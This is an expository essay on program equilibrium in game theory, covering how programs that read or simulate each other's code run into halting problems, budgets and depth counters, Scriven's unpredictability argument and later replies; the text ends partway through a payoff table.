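# Halting as a requirement on decision procedures that predict other agents

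## Programs that decide by predicting each other

Suppose two agents each have to make a choice, and what each gets depends on both choices. Each would like to know the other's choice before making its own, so agent A tries to predict B's choice by working through B's reasoning. If B's reasoning begins by working through A's, then A has to work through B working through A, and so on without end. The two agents might never choose. Game theorists, decision theorists and computer scientists have all encountered this problem, but most accounts of rational choice don't address how much a decision procedure is worth if it may never return a decision.

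A decision procedure is a fixed set of instructions that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. It halts if it returns an action after finitely many steps. This requirement rarely causes trouble for people, who act once they lose patience or run out of time, but written instructions continue until one of them stops the process. Much of the work on the problem therefore uses computer programs as the agents, because halting then has an exact meaning and one agent can examine another completely by reading its code.

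### Program games

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) assumes that the players know each other's algorithms. Game theory usually assumes instead that they know each other to be rational, but Howard objected that this is unclear until someone defines "rational". He took the idea of known algorithms from the economist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with numbers on their foreheads that encode their whole programs.

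In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the others' source code, and the programs' outputs are the actions played. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz traced the possibility of programs reading each other's code to John von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

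The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Opening it is cooperation (C), and keeping it closed is defection (D). Payoffs vary between papers, but all later examples here use the following numbers, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
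| Row plays D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets exactly 1 more from D than from C, whatever the other does. Two players who choose directly therefore both play D and get 0, although each would get 2 if both played C. Submitting programs changes nothing if the programs ignore each other's code, but new equilibria appear once a program's action can depend on the code it receives.

Under this definition, however, the programs' outputs are the actions, so a program that runs forever produces no action. The game is not fully defined until someone specifies what happens in that case.

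### Why no test can sort out the programs that halt

In a general-purpose programming language, no referee can reliably inspect every submission and reject the programs that might run forever. The obstacle is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's code and input whether the program will ever stop. The proof that no program can solve it goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

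Suppose a program T takes the code of any program P and any input x, always halts, and correctly determines whether P halts on x. One could then use T to write another program, Q, which takes the code of a program P and uses T to check whether P halts when given its own code. Q loops forever if T returns "halts" and stops if T returns "runs forever". If Q halts when it runs on its own code, then T returns "halts", so Q loops forever. If Q does not halt, then T returns "runs forever", so Q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so T cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it applies each program to its own code, and these pairs form the diagonal of a table with programs down the side and their codes along the top.

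The result extends directly to games. For any program P and input x, the game program "run P on x, ignore the result, then play C" returns an action if and only if P halts on x. A referee who could recognise the game programs that always return an action could therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this limit to other properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine correctly in every case which programs have it. The same limit applies to the question a player cares about most, which is whether the opponent's program plays C against the player's own. The game program from the last paragraph plays C if P halts on x and otherwise plays nothing, so a perfect predictor of cooperation would also be a perfect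 halting test.

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a conversation with Filan, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". This check is pointless, but any program can do it. Researchers often work around Rice's theorem by replacing a question about what a program computes with a similar question that they can answer. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) wanted their programs to react when an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers. No program can detect such dependence in general, so theirs detect whether the opponent's program accesses the numbers at all. This occasionally causes a false alarm, when a program reads its numbers but doesn't use them.

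Limits of this kind also apply to games in which the players don't read each other's code. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games (1996)* is about games that the same players play repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. In many of these games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) can carry out a strategy to which no Turing machine can play a best reply.

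Both theorems allow proofs that particular programs halt. The program "play D" plainly halts, and so does a program that counts down to zero from the length of its opponent's code before it plays, because a whole number can go down only finitely many times before it reaches zero. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that programs in their setting may fail to halt, and then consider only programs that provably halt on all inputs. Turing's argument rules out a single method that correctly decides whether any given program halts. It does not rule out a cautious method that sometimes answers "cannot tell", or a restricted language in which every program halts by construction.

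### Four grades of halting

A guarantee that a program halts can be strong or weak, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

The strictest requirement is that a program halt within a budget, a limit fixed in advance on the number of steps it may use. For example, a program could simulate its opponent by running the opponent's code for at most 1,000 steps. If the simulation outputs an action within that limit, the program copies it. Otherwise, the program plays a default action, D. The longest time such a program may take can be worked out before the game. Howard thought that a tournament between programs would need a rule of this sort, specifying either a time or a number of steps.

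He also considered a looser rule, that a program "must always stop eventually". One program that satisfies this rule counts the characters in its opponent's code and plays C if the number is even and D if it is odd. Every run ends, but no single limit covers all runs because the opponent's code can be any length.

Programs that use random draws may meet a weaker requirement, halting with probability one, which means that the runs on which they never halt have total probability zero. For example, suppose a program tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and then plays C. The program is not certain to halt on every run, because every toss could come up tails. But the probability of no heads in n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability one.

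A program can halt with probability one and still have an infinite average running time. The coin program has a finite average, since it needs 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 tosses in expectation. Suppose it is changed so that, if the first heads comes on toss n, it waits 2ⁿ steps before playing C. It still halts with probability one, because a finite wait follows every first heads. But its expected wait is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Over repeated runs, the average wait would grow without limit. A finite expected running time is therefore a stronger property than halting with probability one, and it implies halting with probability one because any positive chance of running forever would make the average infinite.

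In a program game, whether a program halts also depends on its opponent. A program that runs its opponent's code to the end and copies the result halts against "play D" but may not halt against a more complex program. Cooper and colleagues therefore define expected payoffs only for programs that halt against each other with probability one. This is enough because events of probability zero don't affect an expected payoff. A program counts as a best response if it does at least as well as any other program that halts together with the opponents' programs. The definition is workable, but it doesn't cover players who might profit from submitting a program that never halts.

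### Comparing code instead of predicting

The simplest program that achieves cooperation plays C if the opponent's code is identical to its own and D otherwise, without making any prediction. Howard published it in 1988 and added, in a note written as his article went to press, that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

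A program can check whether its opponent's text matches its own without containing an endless series of nested copies of itself. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for "my program". Howard's program does without one. It has two parts, a list of instructions and a quotation of that list. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks, so only one level of quotation is necessary. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Kleene's recursion theorem, a general result in computability, guarantees that the same technique, which programmers call quining, works in other programming languages.

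CliqueBot always halts, within a limit set by the length of its own code. If its code has n characters, it compares at most n characters with the opponent's code, checks that the opponent's code ends at the same place, and plays. It never runs the opponent's program, so a loop in that program can't keep CliqueBot from halting.

Two copies of CliqueBot are also a program equilibrium. Their code is identical, so both play C and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other text, CliqueBot plays D against it, and that player gets 0 by playing D or −1 by playing C, so neither player gains by deviating. CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate.

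Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five of "play D", in which every entrant plays every other once. A defector gets 0 from each of its nine games. A self-recognising entrant gets 2 from each of its four twins and 0 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 8. With Howard's own payoffs, which give 1 for mutual defection, a defector totals 9 and a self-recognising entrant 13. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, because a lone CliqueBot among defectors does no better than they do.

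### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same device reaches far beyond mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's main result uses the minimax payoff, the most that a player can secure when the others try to hold that player's payoff down. For player i it is

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff),

where the others may randomise, each independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the worst Column can do to Row is to play D, and Row's best reply is D, so the minimax payoff is 0 for both players.

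The theorem is that a list of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least the minimax payoff. A list is feasible if the players could produce it with independent, possibly random, strategies. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games that circulated among them before anyone published it. In a repeated game, the players can punish a defector in later rounds. A program game lasts a single round, but the programs can read each other's code and punish a defector in that round.

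To prove that such payoffs can arise, Tennenholtz wrote one program for all the players to submit. It stores the strategy each player should follow if everyone submits it. For each possible deviator, it also stores the strategies the other players use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. When it runs, it compares the other players' programs with its own text in order. If it finds a difference, it plays its part in punishing that player. Otherwise, it plays the strategy stored for the case where everyone submits it. A lone deviator therefore gets at most the minimax payoff.

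In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreed profile need not be fair. Suppose Row always plays C and Column plays C half the time. Row then gets 2 or −1 with equal chances, an average of 1/2, while Column averages 5/2. Because both averages exceed 0, it is an equilibrium for both players to submit the same program, which follows this arrangement against a program with identical text and plays D against any other. If Column cooperates only a third of the time, Row averages exactly 0 and still has nothing to gain by deviating. No equilibrium can give a player less than 0, because the program "play D" gets at least 0 against anything. The theorem shows that many outcomes are possible when programs can read each other's code, but it gives no way to choose among them.

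Tennenholtz ensured that programs halt by limiting the language. His programs can assign values, compare two items, branch on the result and perform an action, but they contain no loops. A reader can confirm that a program always answers by checking that every branch ends in an action. Tennenholtz remarks that a richer language would need a rule that each program reach an action regardless of the other players' programs, and he considers this straightforward. The rule is easy to state, but Turing's argument implies that no referee could tell by inspection, for every program, whether it follows the rule.

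*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) explains that the restriction was meant to avoid an infinite regress in which each program simulates the other and neither halts first. The restricted language prevents this because it has no command for running another program. Its only comparisons are for sameness and difference, so a program can check only whether its opponent's code matches the text of another program in the game. The folk theorem therefore holds for programs that make no predictions.

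### One extra space

The cost of this approach shows up as soon as two people write their programs separately. Here are two versions of CliqueBot:

```
if opponent_code == my_code: play C, else play D
if opponent_code == my_code:  play C, else play D
```

If two programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, an extra space after a colon in one of them makes both play D, and the players get 0 each instead of 2. Rewording a program has the same effect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Howard had already noticed that extra spaces would split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else over minute differences, a pattern he called "scarcely unknown in the real world".

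Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a poor citizen because it defects against a program that does the same thing in a different format. The respelled CliqueBot is a harder case because, as Filan pointed out to Oesterheld, it behaves differently from the original. Each version plays C against its own copies and D against copies of the other. A rule of cooperating with any program that behaves identically would therefore not lead the two versions to cooperate, and by Rice's theorem no program could apply that rule in general.

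Several proposals still compare source code but relax the requirement that the two programs be identical. A program could carry a list of acceptable codes, though Barasz and colleagues object that this takes the set of cooperators as given. Its author must also list only programs that would cooperate in return. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the code could differ. The subroutines would still have to match, and each program would need a way to find the other's. He also described two different programs that recognise each other but not themselves, which shows that the partners need not be copies, although someone still has to design them as a pair.

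All of these repairs leave it to the program's author, rather than the program, to recognise a cooperator before the game starts. That may be good enough where the players can talk beforehand. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) grants that two people could agree on a text and submit it, but he thinks such agreement is very difficult for programs that different people write at different times and that do more than play one small game. He judged Tennenholtz's equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". A program that responded to its opponent's action instead of its opponent's source text would not be affected by an extra space. The direct way to learn that action is to run the opponent's code, but Howard saw that if both programs try this, they "will compute indefinitely".

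## Two programs that run each other

The program that Howard warned about needs only two instructions:

```
run opponent_code on my_code until it returns an action
play that action
```

This plain simulator is a one-round version of tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's last move. The simulator rewards an opponent for cooperating, and Oesterheld described it to Filan as naive but intuitive.

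The simulator works as intended against a program that always plays the same action. If the opponent is "play D", the simulator runs it once, gets D and plays D, so both players get 0. If the opponent is "play C", the simulator plays C and both get 2, although the simulator's owner could have got 3 by defecting. The simulator also works as intended against CliqueBot, which returns D on the simulator's code, so both programs play D.

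The simulator halts against an opponent exactly when the opponent halts on the simulator's code. If the opponent halts and makes no random draws, it takes the same action in the simulation and in the game, because both run the same program on the same input. The simulator therefore plays C only if the opponent does, so the opponent can't exploit it.

Suppose both players submit the plain simulator. Row's program begins by running Column's program on Row's code. That run begins by running Row's program on Column's code, and the cycle repeats. Every run waits for the run it started to return an action, so none gets past its first instruction. On an actual computer, each waiting run also takes up memory, so the programs would eventually crash without returning an action.

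Counting steps proves that the chain has no end. Suppose Row's run finished after t steps. It would contain a complete run of Column's program and at least one further step to play the action, so Column's run would take at most t − 1 steps. But Column's run would also contain a complete run of Row's program, which would then take at most t − 2 steps. The same run can't take t steps and also t − 2 or fewer. The argument doesn't depend on the wording of the two programs, so it also covers simulators that different people wrote.

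One simple repair is to apply CliqueBot's test first and simulate only an opponent that fails it. Two exact copies then cooperate at once. But if two versions of the repaired program differ by even one space, both tests fail when they meet, each program starts simulating the other, and the regress returns. Each version still halts against its own copies, so a programmer who checks only that a program halts against itself will miss this problem.

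### When only one player simulates

The plain simulator does well if Row submits it first and Column then chooses a reply. Column earns 2 by playing C against it and 0 by playing D, so Column's best reply is to cooperate, and the program "play C" is enough. Oesterheld compared this arrangement with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Column could reply with a second simulator and make both programs loop forever, but has no reason to, since Column can already work out how Row's program will respond.

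Here Row submits first, but Row's action depends on Column's, so information flows in the opposite direction to the order of submission. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an essay on program games, argues that the flow of information often matters more than the order in time. It lists four possibilities for two decisions: neither depends on the other, A's depends on B's, B's depends on A's, or each depends on the other. Only the last produces a regress.

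In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the one-sided case, where one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. They suggest that being able to predict an AI agent accurately in this way could make trust and cooperation easier.

### Two consistent outcomes

If a is Row's action and b is Column's, Row's program requires a = b and Column's requires b = a, which is the same equation. The solutions are (C, C) and (D, D). Both players prefer (C, C), but neither program compares the two solutions or chooses between them. Each only waits for the other's action. The rules of the game therefore don't determine an outcome, even though two outcomes are consistent with them.

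Instead of running each other, the programs could look directly for a consistent pair of actions. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed searching for fixed points, which are combinations of actions in which every program's action is the right response to the others'. Barasz and colleagues later objected that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't yield an algorithm. *In Strategic Time* addresses cases with several fixed points by giving the predicting module a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. The module would look for a proof that the opponent returns one of them, and report an error if it found none. The list settles which solution the module should prefer, but the module still needs a limit on its search.

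### Step budgets

The obvious way to limit the simulation is to give it a budget of k steps and play a default action if it times out. Suppose the simulator uses one step to start the simulation, one for each step of the opponent's program, and one to play. A run that times out then takes k + 2 steps.

If both players submit this program with k = 1,000, Row's simulation can succeed only if Column's run finishes within 1,000 steps, which requires Column's simulation of Row to succeed too. Each run would then have to be two steps longer than the other, which is impossible. So both simulations time out, and each run takes 1,002 steps, two more than the other program's budget. With budgets of a million, each run takes 1,000,002 steps and both simulations time out again. This happens because simulating a program step by step takes longer than running it. A search for a proof about the opponent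 can succeed under equal budgets, because a proof can be much shorter than the run it describes.

Unequal budgets let one simulation succeed. If Row has 2,000 steps and Column has 1,000, Column's simulation times out and Column plays its default after 1,002 steps. Row's simulation runs long enough to reach that action, and Row copies it after 1,004 steps. Row has predicted Column correctly, but the default of the program with the smaller budget has determined both actions.

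| Row's budget and default | Column's budget and default | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, D | 1,000, D | D, D | 0, 0 |
| 1,000, C | 1,000, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| 1,000, C | 1,000, D | C, D | −1, 3 |
| 2,000, D | 1,000, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| 2,000, C | 1,000, D | D, D | 0, 0 |

Row needs a budget of at least 1,002 steps for this, and considerably more on a real machine. If simulating one step of another program takes ten steps, Column runs for 10,002 steps before it returns its default, and Row's budget has to cover all of them.

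Default D is safe because the program plays C only after it has observed its opponent return C on the same input. However, it also defects against slow cooperators. A program that counts to 1,001 and then plays C gets −1 against a default-D simulator with a budget of 1,000. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an essay by a programmer looking for a way to avoid nested simulations, illustrates this with BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second and defects if no answer has arrived. BudgetBot can therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated with it but needed more time to decide.

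A pair of default-D simulators is also not a program equilibrium. Both players get 0, but if Column switched to "play C", Row's simulation would finish at once, Row would copy the C, and Column would get 2. The resulting pair isn't an equilibrium either, since Row could switch to "play D" and get 3.

Default C gives two simulators the intended outcome, but a very simple program can exploit them by waiting 1,001 steps and then playing D. The simulation times out, the simulator plays C, and the waiting program gets 3 while the simulator gets −1. The opponent can read the budget in the simulator's code, so increasing the budget only means that the opponent has to wait longer.

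Programmers have used delays like this in practice. According to the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a report on a 2013 online contest, several entries that simulated their opponents set timers so that they could stop and defect against slow ones. An entrant called Quinn submitted a program that waited nine seconds before defecting against most opponents. A program that timed out scored 0, and an opponent that defected against it scored 1, the same as for mutual defection. Quinn therefore gained no points from the delay, but hoped to make anyone who ran the program twice lose a point.

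### Depth counters

When two programs that simulate each other have equal budgets, the outermost simulation runs out first because it started counting first. Every simulation inside it stops too, and none returns an action. A commenter on *A failed solution* suggested fixing this with a shared allowance of computing steps, or "gas". Each program gives part of its gas to the simulation it starts, so the innermost simulation has the least and stops first.

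Suppose each program passes on half its gas and plays C without simulating if it has less than 100. Starting from 800, successive runs have 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 units. The run with 50 plays C, and each earlier run has enough gas left to copy that action, so both players get 2.

A depth counter does the same job with less arithmetic. Each program receives a number n along with its opponent's code:

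```
if n == 0: play C
else: run opponent_code on my_code with counter n - 1, and play the result
```

If the real game starts at n = 3, Row's program runs Column's at n = 2, which runs Row's at n = 1, which runs Column's at n = 0. That last run returns C, and the three runs above it copy it. Column's program does the same with the roles swapped, so both play C after four runs each.

But every program in the chain can also read the counter. Consider an opponent with this code:

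```
if n == 3: play D
else: play C
```

Row's program runs the opponent at n = 2, gets C and plays C. In the game the opponent runs at n = 3 and plays D, so it gets 3 and Row gets −1. The opponent cooperates in every simulation, however many Row starts. Replacing the C at n = 0 with D doesn't help, because Row's simulation of this opponent never reaches n = 0. A default of D protected the simulator that had a step budget because the simulated opponent had exactly the same input as the real one. A counter or an amount of gas makes the inputs different, and the opponent can act on the difference.

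Even if the referee hides the counter from the programs and enforces the limit from outside, an opponent can still work out whether it is in the real game or a simulation. Suppose calls up to three levels below the real game run normally, and any deeper call automatically returns C. The opponent makes a chain of three nested calls that ends in "play D". In the real game, all three calls fit within the limit, and D comes back. In a simulation one level down, the last call is too deep, and C comes back instead. The opponent then plays D in the game and C in the simulation, as if it had read the counter. To prevent this, the referee would have to ensure that the limit has no effect a program can detect.

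### Testing against a simpler program

Programs can also run each other without a counter if they change the input. A program could run its opponent on the code of "play C", rather than on its own code, and cooperate if the opponent does. Two such programs halt quickly. Each runs the other on "play C", and the simulated opponent then runs "play C", which returns C, so the simulated opponent and the program running it both return C.

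*A failed solution* tries this method and describes a program that defeats it. This program runs its opponent with no input. If the opponent is "play C", it ignores the missing input and returns C, so the program cooperates. If the opponent is the testing program, it fails with an error when it tries to run the missing input, so the program defects. The program therefore passes the test and defects in the game. According to the essay, fixing this particular trick wouldn't help, because an opponent can always distinguish a test against a program that ignores its input from a game against one that doesn't. An even simpler opponent could check whether the code it received is "play C".

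A better stopping rule must therefore end the chain of simulations and lead two willing cooperators to (C, C), without giving (C, D) to an opponent that merely waits. It must also give a simulated program no sign that it is being simulated, which rules out a visible counter and a substitute opponent. Stopping at random is one candidate, because a program can use a private random draw to decide whether to simulate at all, without changing the opponent's code or input in any run.

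## An opponent that does the opposite of any prediction

Two programs that simulate each other never halt, although both owners want to cooperate. In other games, a player gains by surprising the opponent, and prediction then fails in a way that no stopping rule can fix. The philosopher Michael Scriven analysed such a player about two decades before anyone studied program games.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with forecasts that fail because people hear them. He noticed that people can also infer a forecast without being told it. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver shows that it expects the driver to crash again, and the driver may respond by taking more care. Someone who knew enough about a predictor could even work out a prediction that the predictor had kept secret, and then do something else.

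### Scriven's proof

Scriven imagined a predictor and a chooser who must pick exactly one of two or more alternatives. The chooser is rational and cares more about surprising the predictor than about which alternative to pick. The gain from surprise, which Scriven calls u, is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst alternatives when the predictor has foreseen the choice. The chooser also has all the information the predictor uses and can work out what follows from it before having to choose.

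Suppose this information implies a true prediction of which alternative the chooser will pick. The chooser can derive the same prediction from the same information, and so picks a different alternative. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

A chooser could also avoid prediction by choosing at random among the n alternatives, in which case the predictor would guess correctly one time in n. Scriven calculated that copying and defying the prediction is worth u/n more than this on average, where u is the value of a surprise. He cared more about a difference in principle. Random choice makes a person as hard to predict as a roulette wheel, but if Scriven is right about the copying strategy, there is no valid prediction to find, however much the predictor learns about the chooser.

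The predictor can't succeed by expecting defiance and reversing its prediction, because the chooser copies the whole calculation, including the reversal, and defies the final prediction. When there are two alternatives, an observer whom the chooser isn't trying to surprise can predict the choice by expecting the opposite of whatever the predictor announces. Scriven accepted this, and added that a chooser with n alternatives can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. He also thought that people could explain the choice exactly after it happened, so he concluded that determinism does not imply predictability.

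Another objection is that the chooser's power to defy is an illusion, because a predictor who knew everything would name an action that the chooser could not avoid. Scriven answered with an experiment. A predictor guesses whether the chooser will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the chooser turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chooser has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows that the chooser can defy an announced prediction, but not that he could always work out an unannounced one in time.

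### Lewis and Richardson's reply

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has done as well as anyone could. Otherwise, Scriven has merely described a predictor who ran out of time. So the proof needs a predictor who finishes the calculation and a chooser, whom they call the avoider, who finishes copying it. Scriven had stated this requirement for the avoider but had not noticed that it also applies to the predictor.

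Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish against each other the Compatibility Premise, and they found no reason to believe it. How much each must calculate depends on how much the other calculates. Suppose each has to take at least one step more than the other to finish. If the avoider uses 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, and the avoider then needs 1,002. Either can get ahead, but no pair of numbers lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson compared this to an arms race, in which two countries may have no pair of armament levels that satisfies both.

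On this account, the side that can calculate more wins. If the predictor finishes its calculation and the avoider doesn't, the avoider never learns what to defy, and the prediction comes true. If the avoider can calculate for longer than the predictor, the predictor has no valid prediction and can only guess.

The premise is easy to miss because "both can finish" has two meanings. It may mean that for any given avoider, some predictor is powerful enough to finish, and vice versa. Lewis and Richardson accepted both of these claims. It may also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider can both finish when they face each other. Scriven's argument needs this second meaning to hold, and Lewis and Richardson denied that it does.

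Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on calculation, who postpones the choice until the copied calculation ends. No predictor with a finite limit could beat this avoider. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and when two unlimited calculators meet, "neither ever stops". They refused to grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Both sides agree that if the predictor and the avoider both finished their calculations, the prediction would be false. They disagree about whether both calculations can halt. Scriven takes for granted that they do when he assumes that the chooser works everything out "prior to the time he must make the choice."

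### The defier in matching pennies

Programs make it possible to settle part of this dispute. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 to Column if they differ.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Row's best plan is to predict Column's side and play it, so the output of Row's program can serve as both the prediction and the action. Suppose Column submits this program, the defier:

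```
run opponent_code on my_code until it returns a side
play the other side
```

The defier runs Row's predictor on the same input that the predictor receives in the game, so a predictor that uses no randomness returns the same side both times. If it returns heads, Row plays heads, the defier plays tails, and Row loses. Row also loses if it returns tails, because the defier then plays heads.

If a predictor always halts, the defier's run of it ends, so the defier also halts and plays the side that the predictor did not name. Every predictor that always halts is therefore wrong about at least one opponent. A predictor that is never wrong can't name a side when given the defier's code, so if its only possible answers are "heads" and "tails", it must run forever on that input. This is a diagonal argument like Turing's proof about the halting problem. Counting only opponents that halt would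 not help, because the defier halts against every predictor that always halts. Some later constructions avoid the contradiction by using oracles that may answer such questions at random, but ordinary deterministic programs can't do this.

A designer also cannot solve the problem by adding a rule such as "if the opponent is the defier, predict tails", because the defier would run the amended predictor, get tails and play heads. Scriven compared his result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that strengthening a system of arithmetic always leaves some formula unprovable. He held that each gain in knowledge about a chooser creates new choices that nobody can predict from it. The defier is an even harder case, because a two-answer predictor will be wrong about this same program no matter what is added to the predictor.

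In the chapter *Computability Constraints in Games*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein presents the predictor and the defier as machines. The predictor runs any opponent to the end and reports its action, so it is right whenever it halts. The defier does the opposite of any prediction, so nobody ever predicts it correctly. If the two meet, each waits for the other and neither halts, as Lewis and Richardson had concluded about two unlimited calculators.

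The defier is an unlimited avoider. If the predictor takes t steps, the defier takes t + 2, so it needs only finitely many steps against any predictor that halts, but no fixed step limit is enough for all such predictors. If the defier had a fixed limit, a predictor with a sufficiently higher limit would see the defier's default action and match it. The impossibility result therefore holds for programs in the mathematical sense, which have unlimited time and memory. For agents with known limits, Lewis and Richardson are right that a predictor with enough additional time can succeed.

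### Machines that always choose the best reply

Economists used the same kind of argument to question their ideal of a player who always takes the best action given what the others do. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) represented each player as a Turing machine that tries to simulate the other's reasoning. Two such machines simulate each other endlessly and never choose, so he concluded that no machine can attain perfect rationality. If the opponent acts without simulating anyone, however, the calculation ends and the player can give the best reply.

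Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, showed that excluding perverse opponents such as the defier may not be enough to avoid such results. His machines receive all the relevant information and must then play, so a machine that computes forever fails. He proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all the opponents are economic optimisers. He traced the result to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational.

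*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) restricts the games as well as the opponents. If both players know each other's algorithms, the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games, and the opponent uses a rational algorithm, then a player can act rationally and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. An opponent that computes forever presumably falls outside this restriction because it never acts. Canning also found that rational play is possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

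In an example from Rubinstein, restricting the opponents makes simulation unnecessary. Row gets 2 if both players choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Column always gets 1 more from a than from b. If Column is certain to avoid b, its inferior action, then the program "play a" is Row's best reply, and it halts without reading Column's code. But that program is wrong against a Column that plays b anyway, and a Row program for such opponents would have to play b.

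### When running forever counts as an action

All these results depend on what happens when a machine never halts. Rubinstein assigned each player a default action that takes effect if their machine runs forever or returns something that isn't an action. He called the assumption arbitrary, but it can determine whether a perfect player exists.

The main example in Hu's *Prediction/Decision Making in Epistemic Logic* (2014) is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend time together but prefer different activities, in this case a board game and a hike. With Rubinstein's payoffs, the game is as follows:

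| | Column plays the board game | Column hikes |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays the board game | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row hikes | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both defaults are to hike. Row can then submit the plain simulator. If Column's program halts, Row matches its action, which is the best reply. If it doesn't halt, Row's program doesn't halt either, so both players hike, which is again Row's best reply. The simulator is therefore perfect against every opponent, even when it runs forever. More generally, Rubinstein showed that both players have such a machine whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

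If Row's default is the board game and Column's is the hike, no program for Row is perfect. Column can submit a program that runs Row's and does the opposite. The two activities differ even if Row's program doesn't halt, because then Column's doesn't halt either and the defaults differ. Row therefore always gets 0, when matching Column would have given at least 1.

In matching pennies, the same rule determines the winner. If both defaults are heads, a Row program that simulates Column and copies the result always matches Column. This holds even against the defier, because both programs then run forever and both show heads. If the defaults differ, the defier wins. But no referee can apply this rule to every pair of programs, because that would require recognising every run that never ends. A referee who applies the default after a deadline has imposed a budget, which again gives the longer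 calculation the advantage.

Rubinstein doubted that economists should base the case for bounded rationality on such proofs. He thought the more interesting difficulties come from plainer limits on time, on a machine's size and on its ability to calculate and observe.

### A regress that ends without a decision

An agent can also fail to reach a decision even when nobody is trying to defy it and it can reason about the entire regress at once. *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation* (Hu and Kaneko, 2014) studies players who don't read code but reason logically from beliefs about each other. An action counts as a good decision only if it is a best reply to every action the player predicts the other might choose. The player must also have some prediction and believe that the other player can foresee the decision.

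Each player believes that the other reasons in the same way, believes that the other believes this, and so on. Simulating these layers one at a time would never end. Hu and Kaneko instead added to their logic a symbol for the whole infinite chain, with rules for drawing conclusions from it. Their players can therefore use the whole chain in a finite proof. The remaining question is whether they can prove that a given action is good, prove that it isn't, or prove neither.

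A player's ability to decide which actions are good depends on whether the game's equilibria are interchangeable. They are interchangeable if combining one player's part of any equilibrium with the other player's part of another always gives an equilibrium. Hu and Kaneko proved that in every such game, a player can decide for each action whether it is good. This includes every game with a single equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, (D, D) is the only equilibrium, so the player concludes that D is good and C is not.

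Hu gives a less obvious example, in which each player has three actions.

| | Column plays R1 | Column plays R2 | Column plays L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays D1 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
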